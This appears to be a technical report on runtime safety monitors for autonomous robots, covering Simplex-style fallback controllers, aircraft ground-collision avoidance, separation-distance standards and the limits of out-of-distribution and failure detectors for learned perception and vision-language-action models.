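For straight-line braking, a single formula gives the recoverable set. Most robots have more variables, such as heading, load and the curve of the path, so engineers have to compute the set numerically. They can do this before the robot starts work, so that the monitor only has to look up whether a state is in the set. The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of variables, and engineers often settle for a set much smaller than the true one. Jäger and colleagues needed about 100 minutes on a laptop for one setting of their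 fallback controller, although they described the robot by only two numbers, its sideways distance from the path and its heading error.

The alternative is to calculate online, with the monitor simulating in each cycle what would happen if the fallback controller took over after the proposed command. It accepts the command if the simulated manoeuvre stays safe and ends in a state that engineers already know to be safe, such as standing still in a clear aisle. The monitor needs no map of the whole recoverable set, and if the load changes, engineers only have to update the simulation. But small errors in the model grow as the simulation runs further ahead, and a simulation that checks the robot's position only at separate instants can miss a collision that happens between checks.

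One simulated path covers only one possible future. Reachability analysis instead computes a set that contains every state the robot could reach within stated limits on grip, noise and other disturbances. If the braking rate on the warehouse floor could be anywhere between 0.75 and 1.5 metres per second squared, the set includes the case in which the robot needs 1.95 metres to stop, and the monitor acts at that distance. To keep the calculation manageable, the software replaces each set with a slightly larger one of a simpler shape. Jäger and colleagues explain that these enlargements accumulate, and eventually the monitor may reject harmless commands. Accurate methods are also often too slow to finish within a control cycle.

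*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) uses online checks to also remove the need to prove the fallback controller correct. The fallback controller proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the untrusted controller's command and ends with one that the robot can repeat forever, such as "stay still". If the monitor finds that the sequence is safe, it stores the sequence and the robot carries out the first command. If the sequence is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the robot carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed.

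The proof is again by induction. The stored sequence is safe at the start, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe one, so the robot always has a safe plan, however badly both controllers behave. Mehmood and colleagues point out that a monitor could satisfy this theorem by rejecting everything. They therefore also prove that the untrusted controller's commands always go through if it only issues commands from which recovery is possible, and the fallback controller and the monitor never miss a safe sequence. In one simulated test, neural networks steered 15 aircraft across a circle at the same time. Two of the aircraft collided without the architecture, but all of them kept 1,500 feet apart with it. The design still needs an accurate model of the system, so it would not have protected the robot on the wet floor.

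### How the assumptions fail

The basic Simplex guarantee depends on five assumptions. Black-Box Simplex relies on the monitor's check and on having a safe sequence of commands at the start, rather than on a correct fallback controller. The table shows one way each of the five assumptions could fail on the warehouse robot, and what an engineer would find in the logs afterwards.

| Assumption | Example of failure | Evidence in the logs |
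|---|---|---|
| The model matches the robot | A wet floor halves the braking rate | Deceleration stays near 0.75 m/s² under full braking; the robot stops closer to obstacles than predicted |
| The state estimate is accurate | The wheel counters report too low a speed | The gap to a fixed obstacle shrinks faster than the reported speed can explain |
| The response is on time | The computer stalls and braking starts after 0.5 s, so the robot needs 1.50 m | More than 0.3 s between the scan and the first drop in speed; missing cycles |
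| The fallback controller works | After a software update, it steers towards a rack while braking | The robot leaves the recoverable set during an intervention, although braking rate and delay match the model |
| The switch works | It keeps passing on the untrusted controller's commands | The monitor records an intervention, but the motor commands still match the untrusted controller's |

Some failures leave no such trace. If the scanner measures every distance 0.3 metres too long, its readings still agree with each other and with the wheel speed, so only a tape measure will reveal the error. Other failures appear only when the fallback controller acts. A robot that hasn't braked hard since the cleaners mopped the aisle has no data on its current grip there. The manager can ask for a full braking test on a clear stretch of floor at the start of each shift. This tests the brakes, the delay,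 the fallback controller and the switch together, but only on that stretch.

Guarantees that hold separately may also fail when the systems are combined. Hobbs and colleagues describe aircraft that carry one system to avoid the ground and another to stay out of forbidden airspace. If both threats arise at once and the aircraft deals with the more urgent one first, it may pull up into the forbidden zone. Each proof holds only if its own fallback controller is in charge. A joint guarantee requires a fallback manoeuvre that stays inside both recoverable sets, which takes more time and money to develop.

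### Evidence from aircraft

The best evidence that such an override works in service comes from the F-16 fighter. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The pilot did not respond to spoken cockpit warnings or the instructor's repeated radio calls. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which had been on the jets for less than two years, then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

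Auto GCAS is a Simplex design in which the untrusted controller is a human. The monitor predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety margin. If the path meets the terrain, the system carries out the manoeuvre, which is always to level the wings and then pull up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

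The designers tried to keep the system from acting too early. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The system's requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. One pilot said in a study that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

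This ordering suits an aircraft with a pilot. Auto GCAS does not intervene during landing, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a supporting subsystem has failed, because the pilot is normally there to fly. An unattended robot has nobody to take over during such gaps, so it would have to stop when its monitor fails. Hobbs and colleagues mention that test pilots trusted Auto GCAS more once they knew it was 98 percent reliable, but the paper does not define that measure. A backup for a pilot can save many lives at 98 percent, but a robot with no other protection has nothing to cover the remaining two percent. Auto GCAS also has an easier task in one respect, because mountains stay where the map shows them, while a robot has to avoid objects that get moved, such as pallets.

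### Evidence from wheeled robots

Jäger and colleagues (2026) tested how well the theorem holds on a real robot, a prototype for delivering parcels on pavements. The safety property is that the robot stays within one metre of a planned path. The fallback controller steers towards a point further along the path, in either a slower or a faster setting. The monitor decides every 0.05 seconds.

They first simulated 4,000 runs in which the robot followed the same equations as the monitor's model, and in each run they reversed the untrusted controller's steering for three seconds. The monitor predicted one control cycle ahead, as the theorem requires, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path. They then drove the physical robot around circular paths and injected faults at random. The table totals the results for three arrangements of the fallback controller and three circle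 sizes.

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Interventions | Violations of the one-metre limit | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The prediction that was sufficient in theory failed in more than half the interventions because the model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delay. Looking further ahead compensated for these errors by making the monitor act earlier. But Jäger and colleagues found the necessary 0.75 seconds by trial and error, so the guarantee for the physical robot depends on those trials as well as the theorem. If the interventions were independent, zero violations in 70 would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 4 percent. The researchers suggest adding slip and motor delay to the offline calculation, which would replace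 the trial and error with a proof.

The monitor had 50 milliseconds to make each decision. Over 81,749 decisions, it took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most. In the last experiment, the untrusted controller was a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. On three runs along an urban test track, with the monitor looking 0.6 seconds ahead, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. Excluding interventions at the start and end, which the researchers left out of the analysis, the monitor intervened about once per run, and never for much more than a second.

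Nesti and colleagues found safe distances by experiment instead of using the formula, because their rover's wheels slide on the floor of the laboratory corridor. The rover can reach about 3 metres per second. As it approaches an obstacle, the monitor limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops it. When the researchers drove the rover at a wall at close to full speed, it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one scanner cycle, or 0.1 seconds.

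The protection at the sides is weaker. The corridor is only about two metres wide, and wider side zones would have caused many false stops. Nesti and colleagues therefore made these zones smaller and relied on the neural network never requesting more than 1 metre per second. This makes safety at the sides depend on the untrusted controller, which a Simplex design is supposed to avoid. In a simulated cyberattack, they doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved and the monitor limited its speed several times, but the rover reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop. This single run is weak evidence about what a worse attack would do.

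### Safe-ROS

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applied formal proof to the monitor and the switch of a working robot. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is widely used software that carries messages between a robot's programs. The robot, the same model of rover that Nesti and colleagues used, is a prototype for inspections at nuclear sites. The researchers took one requirement from an earlier hazard analysis, that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

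Supporting software reads the laser scan and records the fact "too close" when the shortest distance is below 5 centimetres. The monitor is a small program with one rule, which is to send a stop message and record the fact "stopped" when "too close" has been recorded. Another program, the interceptor, sits between the navigation software and the wheels. It passes on speed commands until it receives a stop message, and then replaces them with zero.

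The researchers used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible execution of a program, to verify that whenever the monitor records "too close", it eventually records "stopped". They also modelled the interceptor in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof tool, and proved that the model outputs zero speed after a stop request and otherwise leaves commands unchanged. In tests, the robot visited three inspection points and returned, first in a simulated nuclear waste store and then in a laboratory with cones and barrels. The monitor intervened several times in simulation, even after the researchers had adjusted the navigation software to keep the robot further from obstacles. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles into the robot's way, and it stopped every time it detected one within the threshold.

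The requirement is an immediate stop, but the proof shows only an eventual one, because the model checker can't express deadlines. The monitor also records "stopped" right after it sends the stop message, without measuring the wheels, so the proof would hold even if the robot had no brakes. No calculation shows that 5 centimetres is enough to stop in. With the warehouse robot's delay and brakes, it would be enough only below about 0.14 metres per second. In the terms of the Simplex theorem, Safe-ROS verifies the logic of a monitor and a switch but does not establish a recoverable set.

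The interceptor also lets the robot keep driving if the monitor crashes or loses its connection, because it stops the robot only when a stop message arrives. A common remedy is a heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence makes the robot stop. The monitor on Nesti and colleagues' balancing pole similarly switches to the fallback controller when the neural network's commands stop arriving.

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say their guarantees apply mainly to the monitor's internal decisions, and that the proofs leave out perception errors, message delays and uncertainty in the motors. The monitor and the navigation software shared a scanner and a computer, although a final version should separate them. The researchers have not shown that the whole robot is safe when the two work together, and they note that a robot may stop in a hazardous place. They call the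 work a proof of concept and accept that a simple hardware cut-off could do what the present monitor does. For a manager, the work is mainly useful as a method, because the researchers can trace the requirement from the hazard analysis to the code and anyone can see what the proof covers.

### The cost of caution

A monitor with a small recoverable set intervenes constantly. If the manager reacted to the leak by telling the supplier to stop the robot whenever anything is within 1.95 metres, at any speed, the robot could never approach a packing table. A monitor that accounts for speed would restrict the robot much less. It would let a robot half a metre from the table move at about 0.85 metres per second if set for a dry floor, and 0.67 if set for a wet one.

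Jäger and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this drawback. Their faster fallback setting returned the robot to its path sooner but had a smaller recoverable set. In simulation, the monitor took over at an average of 0.39 metres from the path with the faster setting, 0.41 with the slower one, and 0.44 when it could use either. Combining the settings therefore gave the untrusted controller more room to operate, but on the physical robot it produced all three violations in the half-second row of the table. A larger recoverable set lets the robot get closer to the real limit, where errors in the model matter most.

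Frequent interventions also put pressure on people to weaken the monitor. The F-16 pilot expected colleagues to switch off a system that gave false alarms, and Nesti and colleagues narrowed their side zones to avoid false stops. A site manager whose robots deliver half as many bins as promised will also be tempted to weaken the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how long the monitor is in control, how much it changes the commands and how close the robot is to the limit when the monitor acts. If most interventions happen far from any obstacle, the monitor is too cautious. If they happen close to obstacles and are becoming more frequent, the untrusted controller has probably got worse, and loosening the threshold would hide this.

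Improving the robot is safer than reducing the margin. If the supplier shortens the delay before braking from 0.3 to 0.1 seconds, the robot needs only 0.90 metres to stop on a dry floor instead of 1.20. If the manager instead sets the existing robot's monitor to 0.90 metres, the robot will hit the pallet at nearly one metre per second, even on a dry floor.

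## Checking what the sensors can and cannot see

Every stopping distance given so far assumes that the scanner has detected the obstacle and measured its distance correctly. If the scanner gets no reading from a person, or the software mistakes the person for part of a rack, good brakes and a correct proof will not protect that person. In the inequality P(*V*) ≤ *δ* + P(not *A*), this risk is part of P(not *A*), the chance that an assumption fails.

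### Safety-rated sensing and learned perception

A laser scanner sweeps pulses of light across a plane and times their reflections, which gives the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. A light curtain runs parallel beams of light between two posts and detects anything that interrupts a beam. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot arms with a scanner that monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm runs at full speed while both fields are empty, slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field, and stops when the person enters the protective field.

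A sensor is safety-rated if its manufacturer has shown, following a standard, how small an object it can detect, at what range and how quickly, and how often it may fail dangerously. The rating does not cover whether the sensor can identify the object. Bricher and Müller (2025) point out in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* that industrial laser scanners cannot tell people from other moving objects. A sheet of cardboard sliding across the aisle stops the robot just as a person would.

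Learned perception usually means a camera and a neural network trained on labelled images. It can recognise a person, and even a hand or a head. Bricher and Müller used such a system to adjust a robot arm's speed according to the nearest body part, which shortened the work cycle by up to 15 percent compared with conventional safety equipment. They describe the work as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system.

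Two details of their set-up show why certification is hard. They measured reaction time by flashing a lamp and timing how long the robot took to slow down. The delay was longest when the lamp lit just after the camera had taken a picture, because most of the processing then had to happen twice. Safety standards require the worst-case delay, which a 300-second test can only estimate. Their software also discards very short distance readings, because errors in matching the camera's two views produce false values near zero. The same rule could discard a true reading of someone right in front of the camera.

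Developers of learned perception systems can usually offer only an error rate measured on a particular set of images. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) note in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* that accuracy on a test set is not enough for the highest safety integrity level.

Whether a sensor can be certified does not depend on whether it is a laser or a camera. DGUV, the German social accident insurance body, lists standards for both laser and stereo-camera systems that monitor a three-dimensional zone. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2022 specification has also led manufacturers to offer certified systems that track people in real time. The manager should therefore ask which function the certificate covers, whatever the sensor. A sensor's certificate does not cover the whole robot.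 *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a light curtain and safety controller that assessors could evaluate by established methods, but makes no such claim for the humanoid's own reaction, because the robot's stopping time depends on how it is balancing and where it is in its stride.

### The separation distance, term by term

The minimum gap calculated earlier is a simplified version of a formula in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people:

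*S* = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ.

The table applies it to the warehouse robot at full speed. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and one second to brake.

| Term | Meaning | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| *S*ₕ | Distance the person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × 1.3 = 2.08 m |
| *S*ᵣ | Distance the robot covers before it brakes | 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 m |
| *S*ₛ | Distance the robot covers while braking | 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 m |
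| *C* | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor registers it | Depends on the sensor |
| *Z*_d | Error in the person's measured position | Depends on the sensor |
| *Z*ᵣ | Error in the robot's position | Depends on the robot |

The first three terms add up to 3.28 metres, and the earlier figure of 3.4 metres included 0.1 metres for measurement error. Nearly two thirds of the total comes from the person's movement, which is why a fixed pallet needed only 1.20 metres.

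The specification assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second when no sensor measures the person's speed. Bricher and Müller report that this assumed speed rises to 2.0 metres per second at distances below half a metre. For a light curtain, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* gives *C* as 8(*w* − 14) millimetres, where *w* is the detection capability, roughly the thickness of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain with a detection capability of 30 millimetres therefore adds 128 millimetres.

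*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* attributes *Z*_d to errors in aligning scans, the division of space into small blocks and low scanner resolution. It puts *Z*_r for a robot arm at about 0.1 millimetres, which is negligible. The warehouse robot's scanner is mounted on the robot and measures the gap directly, so an error in the robot's position hardly affects that measurement. The position error does matter when the software decides which readings belong to racks on the map.

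A supplier may have a good reason to leave out a term. Bricher and Müller omit *S*ₛ and count the person's movement only during the reaction time, because their robot, instead of stopping, slows to a speed at which contact should be harmless. With the warehouse robot's numbers, their version would give 0.48 + 0.45 = 0.93 metres, which would be unsafe for a machine that must never touch a person while moving.

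The formula was also written for a different kind of machine. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporates ISO/TS 15066, but its first part excludes applications with mobile platforms, as Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The arithmetic still holds for a wheeled robot because it includes the movement of both the robot and the person. ISO 13855, the standard on where to place protective devices, may fit better. Its 2024 edition adds a calculation for mobile machines when the direction of a person's approach is unknown, according to *Safety of machinery positioning of safeguards* from BSI, the British standards body.

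The amount of work the robot loses to this gap varies widely. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), software recalculated the distance every 0.1 seconds, and production took 11 percent longer than it would have without interventions. Parma and colleagues simulated a robot arm for 15,000 seconds alongside recorded human movements. Under the standard method, the arm ran at 15 percent of its planned pace on average and completed 41 laps, compared with 994 for a method that let the arm leave its path to avoid people. The robots and tasks differ, but the loss must depend partly on how often people come near. At night, when only a few cleaners and guards are in the building, the manager can set a large gap without losing much work.

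### A person who steps out from behind a rack

At full speed, the warehouse robot cannot stop in time for a guard who steps out from behind a rack two metres ahead and keeps coming towards it. Even if the scanner detects the guard immediately, the robot hits them about 0.7 seconds later, still moving at 0.93 metres per second.

To find a safe speed, solve the separation formula for *v*. With *g* as the gap after subtracting *C* and the measurement errors, and the earlier symbols for walking speed (*h*), delay (*t*) and deceleration (*a*), the highest safe speed is

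*v* = √(*h*² + (*at*)² + 2*ag*) − *at* − *h*.

Parma and colleagues give an equivalent formula for robot arms. For *g* = 2 metres, it gives √(2.56 + 0.20 + 6.00) − 0.45 − 1.60, or about 0.91 metres per second. Subtracting 0.1 metres from *g* for measurement error lowers the speed to 0.86 metres per second. The robot must already be moving no faster than this when the guard appears.

Even with better detection, the robot would have to slow down. If it reacted in 0.1 seconds instead of 0.3, it could approach the corner at up to 1.18 metres per second. With no delay, the limit would be 1.33 metres per second, still below full speed. The guarantee at a blind corner therefore comes from the speed limit, and the sensor only has to detect a person once they are in view.

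The speed limit falls quickly as the corner gets closer. If a person could first appear one metre away, the robot may move at only 0.35 metres per second. At 0.48 metres the safe speed is zero, because the person covers that distance before the robot begins to brake. The route should therefore stay more than 0.48 metres from the ends of racks, or the site needs a barrier that keeps people from stepping out that close.

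Engineers can store these limits on the robot's map. The robot must start braking gently about half a metre ahead to slow from 1.5 to 0.91 metres per second, and each two-metre stretch at the lower speed adds about one second to the trip. A stored limit fails when someone stacks pallets in the aisle and creates a corner that the map doesn't show. To cover this case, the software can find every edge that blocks the scanner's view and calculate the speed as if a person were about to step out from behind it.

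### Detecting unfamiliar input

Speed limits address the risk to people the sensors can't detect yet. But the neural network can also fail to recognise someone in full view of the camera. To address this, many developers use out-of-distribution detection, which tries to identify inputs unlike the network's training data.

Such a detector calculates a score *s*(*x*) for each image *x* and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold *τ*. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines two common kinds of score. One measures how far the network's internal description of the image is from its descriptions of the training images. The other measures how uncertain the network is about which label to choose. Engineers often set *τ* so that a chosen share of familiar images, say 5 percent, cause false alarms. This doesn't determine how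 many unfamiliar images the detector will miss, since they don't have those images in advance.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50 percent and perfect separation gives 100.

Unfamiliar images are not necessarily dangerous. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which brightening a set of test images reduced a network's accuracy from 93.7 to 80.4 percent. A detector that rejected all the brightened images would mostly have discarded correct answers. In the warehouse, a new colour of bin may not affect whether the robot detects people.

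Familiar-looking images can also mislead the network. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its internal representations of the two overlapped heavily. A distance-based detector reached an AUROC of 53.7 percent, barely better than guessing. Similarly, a network trained mainly on upright workers might represent a crouching person in a grey coat much like a wrapped pallet.

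Guérin and colleagues also simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images in 54 combinations of datasets and networks, using the known labels. Even where the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector usually missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were blurred or deliberately manipulated.

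### Miss rates and false alarms in recent studies

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. The first used fixed rules to check whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the specified operating conditions. The second, a novelty monitor, compared each image's brightness, saturation, amount of detail and number of edges with those of the training images. The third, a network monitor, compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections. The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training, and the network made an error on 20.2 percent of the images. All figures in the table are percentages of all images.

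| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Novelty of the image | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Network's internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three together | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The novelty monitor missed about four fifths of the errors. The three monitors together caught nearly half, but they also rejected correct results for almost a third of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

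The researchers then degraded the images artificially. With moderate defocus blur, the novelty monitor rejected every image, so it missed no errors. With moderate frosted blur, the network made errors on 38.6 percent of images, and the monitor missed about 85 percent of those errors. A monitor's performance on one kind of degradation therefore does not reliably predict its performance on another.

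Zimmermann and colleagues studied people missed by a detector, a failure closer to the manager's concern. They ran YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on 2,693 photographs from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes. YOLOv8 found 64.3 percent of the people. Three detectors of unfamiliar input scored AUROCs between 52.5 and 54.3 percent at identifying the photographs with missed people. A monitor that the researchers had trained on YOLOv8's past failures scored 92.9 percent.

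When they set this monitor to reject 5 percent of the photographs in which the detector had found everyone, the detector found 84.5 percent of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted, missing more than one in seven. In photographs with rain, snow or fog, the monitor raised that share only from 66.1 to 71.4 percent. Across six unfamiliar kinds of image, most of them drawings, paintings and other artwork, the share averaged 34.2 percent in the paper's results, although its conclusion gives about 85 percent.

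These figures don't measure how often a robot would miss a person in its path, because they count loosely placed detections as misses and come from everyday photographs, which contain many distant or partly hidden people. A robot also takes many pictures of the same person, which gives it more chances to detect them. But consecutive pictures are nearly identical, so a network that misses someone in one may well miss them in the next. Engineers therefore can't simply multiply the miss rates together to get the chance of missing the person in every picture.

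Detectors that monitor the robot's own motion have produced better figures. In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) compared a humanoid's movements with the predictions of a model trained in simulation, and detected 89 percent of abnormal runs in 78 hardware trials. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) reports an AUROC of up to 96 percent on a mobile robot, but leaves camera and laser-scanner data to future work. Neither result shows that such a detector would catch a robot's failure to see a person, because that failure may not affect the robot's motion until it hits them.

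### Judging a detector by the errors of the whole system

For a camera-guided robot to hit someone, several things have to go wrong in sequence. The chance of a collision each time a person crosses the robot's path is roughly

P(misread) × P(no alarm, if misread) × P(no other protection works in time, if misread without an alarm).

Published tests of novelty detectors often measure a different quantity, the chance that the detector misses an unfamiliar image. Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should instead test whether monitors catch the network's actual errors, and they found that the two tests can rank monitors differently.

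In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers should judge the competence of the whole robot in unfamiliar conditions. An error about a bin on a high shelf may have no consequences, but missing a person for half a second can have serious ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) observes that most research examines only how unfamiliar data affects the learned component, and warns that a network's accuracy does not measure its safety.

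There is still a reasonable case for novelty alarms. A safety case covers only certain operating conditions, as the same paper notes, so an alarm about a flooded aisle outside those conditions is correct whether or not the camera misreads anything. Researchers can also test a monitor against labelled images in an afternoon, while whole-system trials are slow and expensive.

The right test depends on what the alarm is for. An alarm that only signals departure from the approved conditions can trigger a mild response, such as lower speed and a note for the morning shift. If the safety case relies on the alarm to prevent a collision, the supplier has to show how often the camera misses a person without triggering the alarm, and whether the robot can still stop when the alarm is triggered. The supplier also has to report how many jobs the robot abandons because of false alarms. These detectors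 examine the input, so they can't show whether the robot's task is failing for another reason.

### Hidden people, glass, dirt, darkness and people on the floor

The table sets out how five awkward conditions affect the two kinds of sensing, and what the site can do about them.

| Condition | Laser scanner | Camera and neural network | Measure on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person behind a rack | No reading | No image of the person | Speed limit; extra sensor at the corner |
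| Clear glass | The beam may pass through, so the measured distance is too long | The network may take the glass for open space | Opaque strips at scanner height |
| Dirt on the sensor | Weaker reflections and shorter range | Blurred or partly covered image | Regular cleaning; a stop when the sensor's self-check fails |
| Darkness | Little effect, because the scanner supplies its own light | Dark, noisy image | Lights on; a light meter that can stop the robot |
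| Person lying down | The scan plane may pass above arms and legs | Training images may show few people in this position | Lower scan plane; tests with a dummy |

The evidence is strongest for hidden people. Zimmermann and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found an object's size and partial concealment to be the main factors in detection failures. Bricher and Müller also report wrong depth values when one object partly covers another, and they average over small areas of the image to reduce the effect. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, treats obstruction, poor light, small body size, rain and snow as conditions that may impair a car's pedestrian sensors. It uses these conditions as stand-ins for sensor problems when it analyses crashes, so its analysis does not measure how often a sensor fails.

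The closest test to a dirty sensor is Dario and colleagues' frosted blur, a rough substitute for a smeared lens, which their novelty monitor mostly failed to flag. Zimmermann and colleagues mention workers in unusual poses as a likely cause of missed detections, but neither study reports separate results for glass, dirty sensors or people lying down. The manager therefore needs the supplier's own tests of these cases, run with the robot's actual sensors at their installed height. Height matters because a scan plane 20 centimetres above the floor might cross the chest of someone lying in the aisle but pass over an outstretched arm.

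### Combining sensors and narrowing the conditions

No proof can protect a person whom the sensors miss, but combining sensors that fail for different reasons partly addresses this problem. Darkness affects a camera but not a laser scanner. Ultrasonic sensors can detect glass because it reflects sound. Parma and colleagues checked the positions from their stereo camera against a sensor that includes radar. If the robot stops whenever either of two sensors indicates that a person is present, it misses fewer people but makes more unnecessary stops.

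The benefit of a second sensor depends on how independent its failures are from the first's. Suppose a scanner and a radar each miss one person in a hundred. If the misses are unrelated, both sensors will miss the same person one time in ten thousand. But if a rack hides one person in five hundred from both sensors, the combined miss rate is at least one in five hundred, which is twenty times as high. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that redundant components may share software, communication links, calibration or a power supply. A sensor fixed above the corner helps more than a second one on the robot, provided the robot slows down when it loses its connection to the fixed sensor.

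Readings from different kinds of sensors will sometimes conflict, and averaging them could make the detection of a person uncertain. Zheng and colleagues would have the perception component report such a conflict as "unknown", as a monitor should also do when data is stale. The robot can then slow down until the readings agree.

The manager can also keep the robot away from conditions in which its sensors are weak by keeping the lights on, marking the glass, forbidding pallets near corners and closing the aisles where a forklift is working. Dario and colleagues note that most monitors of operating conditions check predefined rules, which engineers can verify and certify. But the rules must match what the network has learned. When the researchers checked their 12,212 training images against the specified range of aircraft positions and angles, only 64 percent complied, and they had to remove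 the rest before training.

Site rules cannot prevent some conditions that the sensors may miss. For example, a guard who collapses in an aisle at night may be lying below the scan plane and in little light for the camera. Before the robot first runs unattended at night, the supplier should show that it stops for a dummy on the floor, with the dummy's limbs in several positions and the lights at their night setting.

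## Judging alarms from robots run by learned models

Suppose the supplier now fits the warehouse robot with an arm that moves items from the shelves to the bin. A vision-language-action model controls the arm and follows instructions such as "put the glass jar in the bin". The monitors described so far can keep the robot away from people and slow it down in unfamiliar conditions, but they can't predict that the arm is about to drop the jar. Developers build failure detectors to predict such failures, and the manager has to decide how much to trust their alarms.

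### Why grasping has no simple recoverable set

For braking, engineers can calculate the recoverable set from speed, distance, delay and traction, and the fallback is always to stop. A grasp, however, depends on the object's shape, weight and softness and on where the fingers touch it. The robot can't measure most of this, and no short formula predicts what happens after contact. Stopping is a poor fallback, because an arm that freezes with a jar half off the shelf won't finish the job and may still drop it. Whether the arm can still succeed also depends on what the neural network will do next, which engineers can only find out by running it.

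A failed run may not have a clear point of no return. *RESCUE* restarted 20 failed runs in a simulator from many points in each run, each time with a short scripted recovery before the robot carried on. In 8 of the 20, a later restart sometimes had a higher chance of success than an earlier one.

Developers therefore record many runs, learn statistically what tends to precede a failure, and have the detector calculate a failure score at each step. The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

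### Where the failure score comes from

Many detectors use the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between the camera image and the movement. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) tested such a detector on three vision-language-action models, π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA. Each model attempted ten long tasks from the simulated benchmark LIBERO, 50 times per task. π0 failed in 19 percent of its runs, π0-FAST in 39 percent and OpenVLA in 46 percent. The researchers went through the runs frame by frame and marked when the robot first went wrong. π0 often repeated a grasp that didn't work, π0-FAST tended to swing the arm about, and OpenVLA often stopped moving.

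The detector learned first from rough signs of trouble in the movement commands, such as erratic or near-zero movements, and then from a few of the marked runs. It trained on three tasks and was tested on the other seven. The better of two versions reached an AUROC of 82 percent for π0 and 83 percent for π0-FAST in telling failed runs from successful ones. For OpenVLA, the two versions reached only 50 and 56 percent, close to guessing.

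FailureSpot builds on *SAFE* (2025), which describes a detector of the same name trained only on whether each run as a whole succeeded. Ma and colleagues object that this teaches the detector to treat the normal beginning of a failed run as part of the failure. On unfamiliar tasks with OpenVLA, SAFE's developers measured an AUROC of 73 percent, but Ma and colleagues measured at most 57 percent. The developers trained it on seven of the ten tasks and Ma and colleagues on three, which may explain part of the difference. A supplier's accuracy figure therefore means little without the number and kind of tasks used to train and test the detector.

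SAFE also includes tests on a physical arm, with 13 tasks and 60 runs of each. In the two failures it illustrates, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper. An alarm at that point is early enough to call for help, but too late to keep a fragile object from breaking when dropped.

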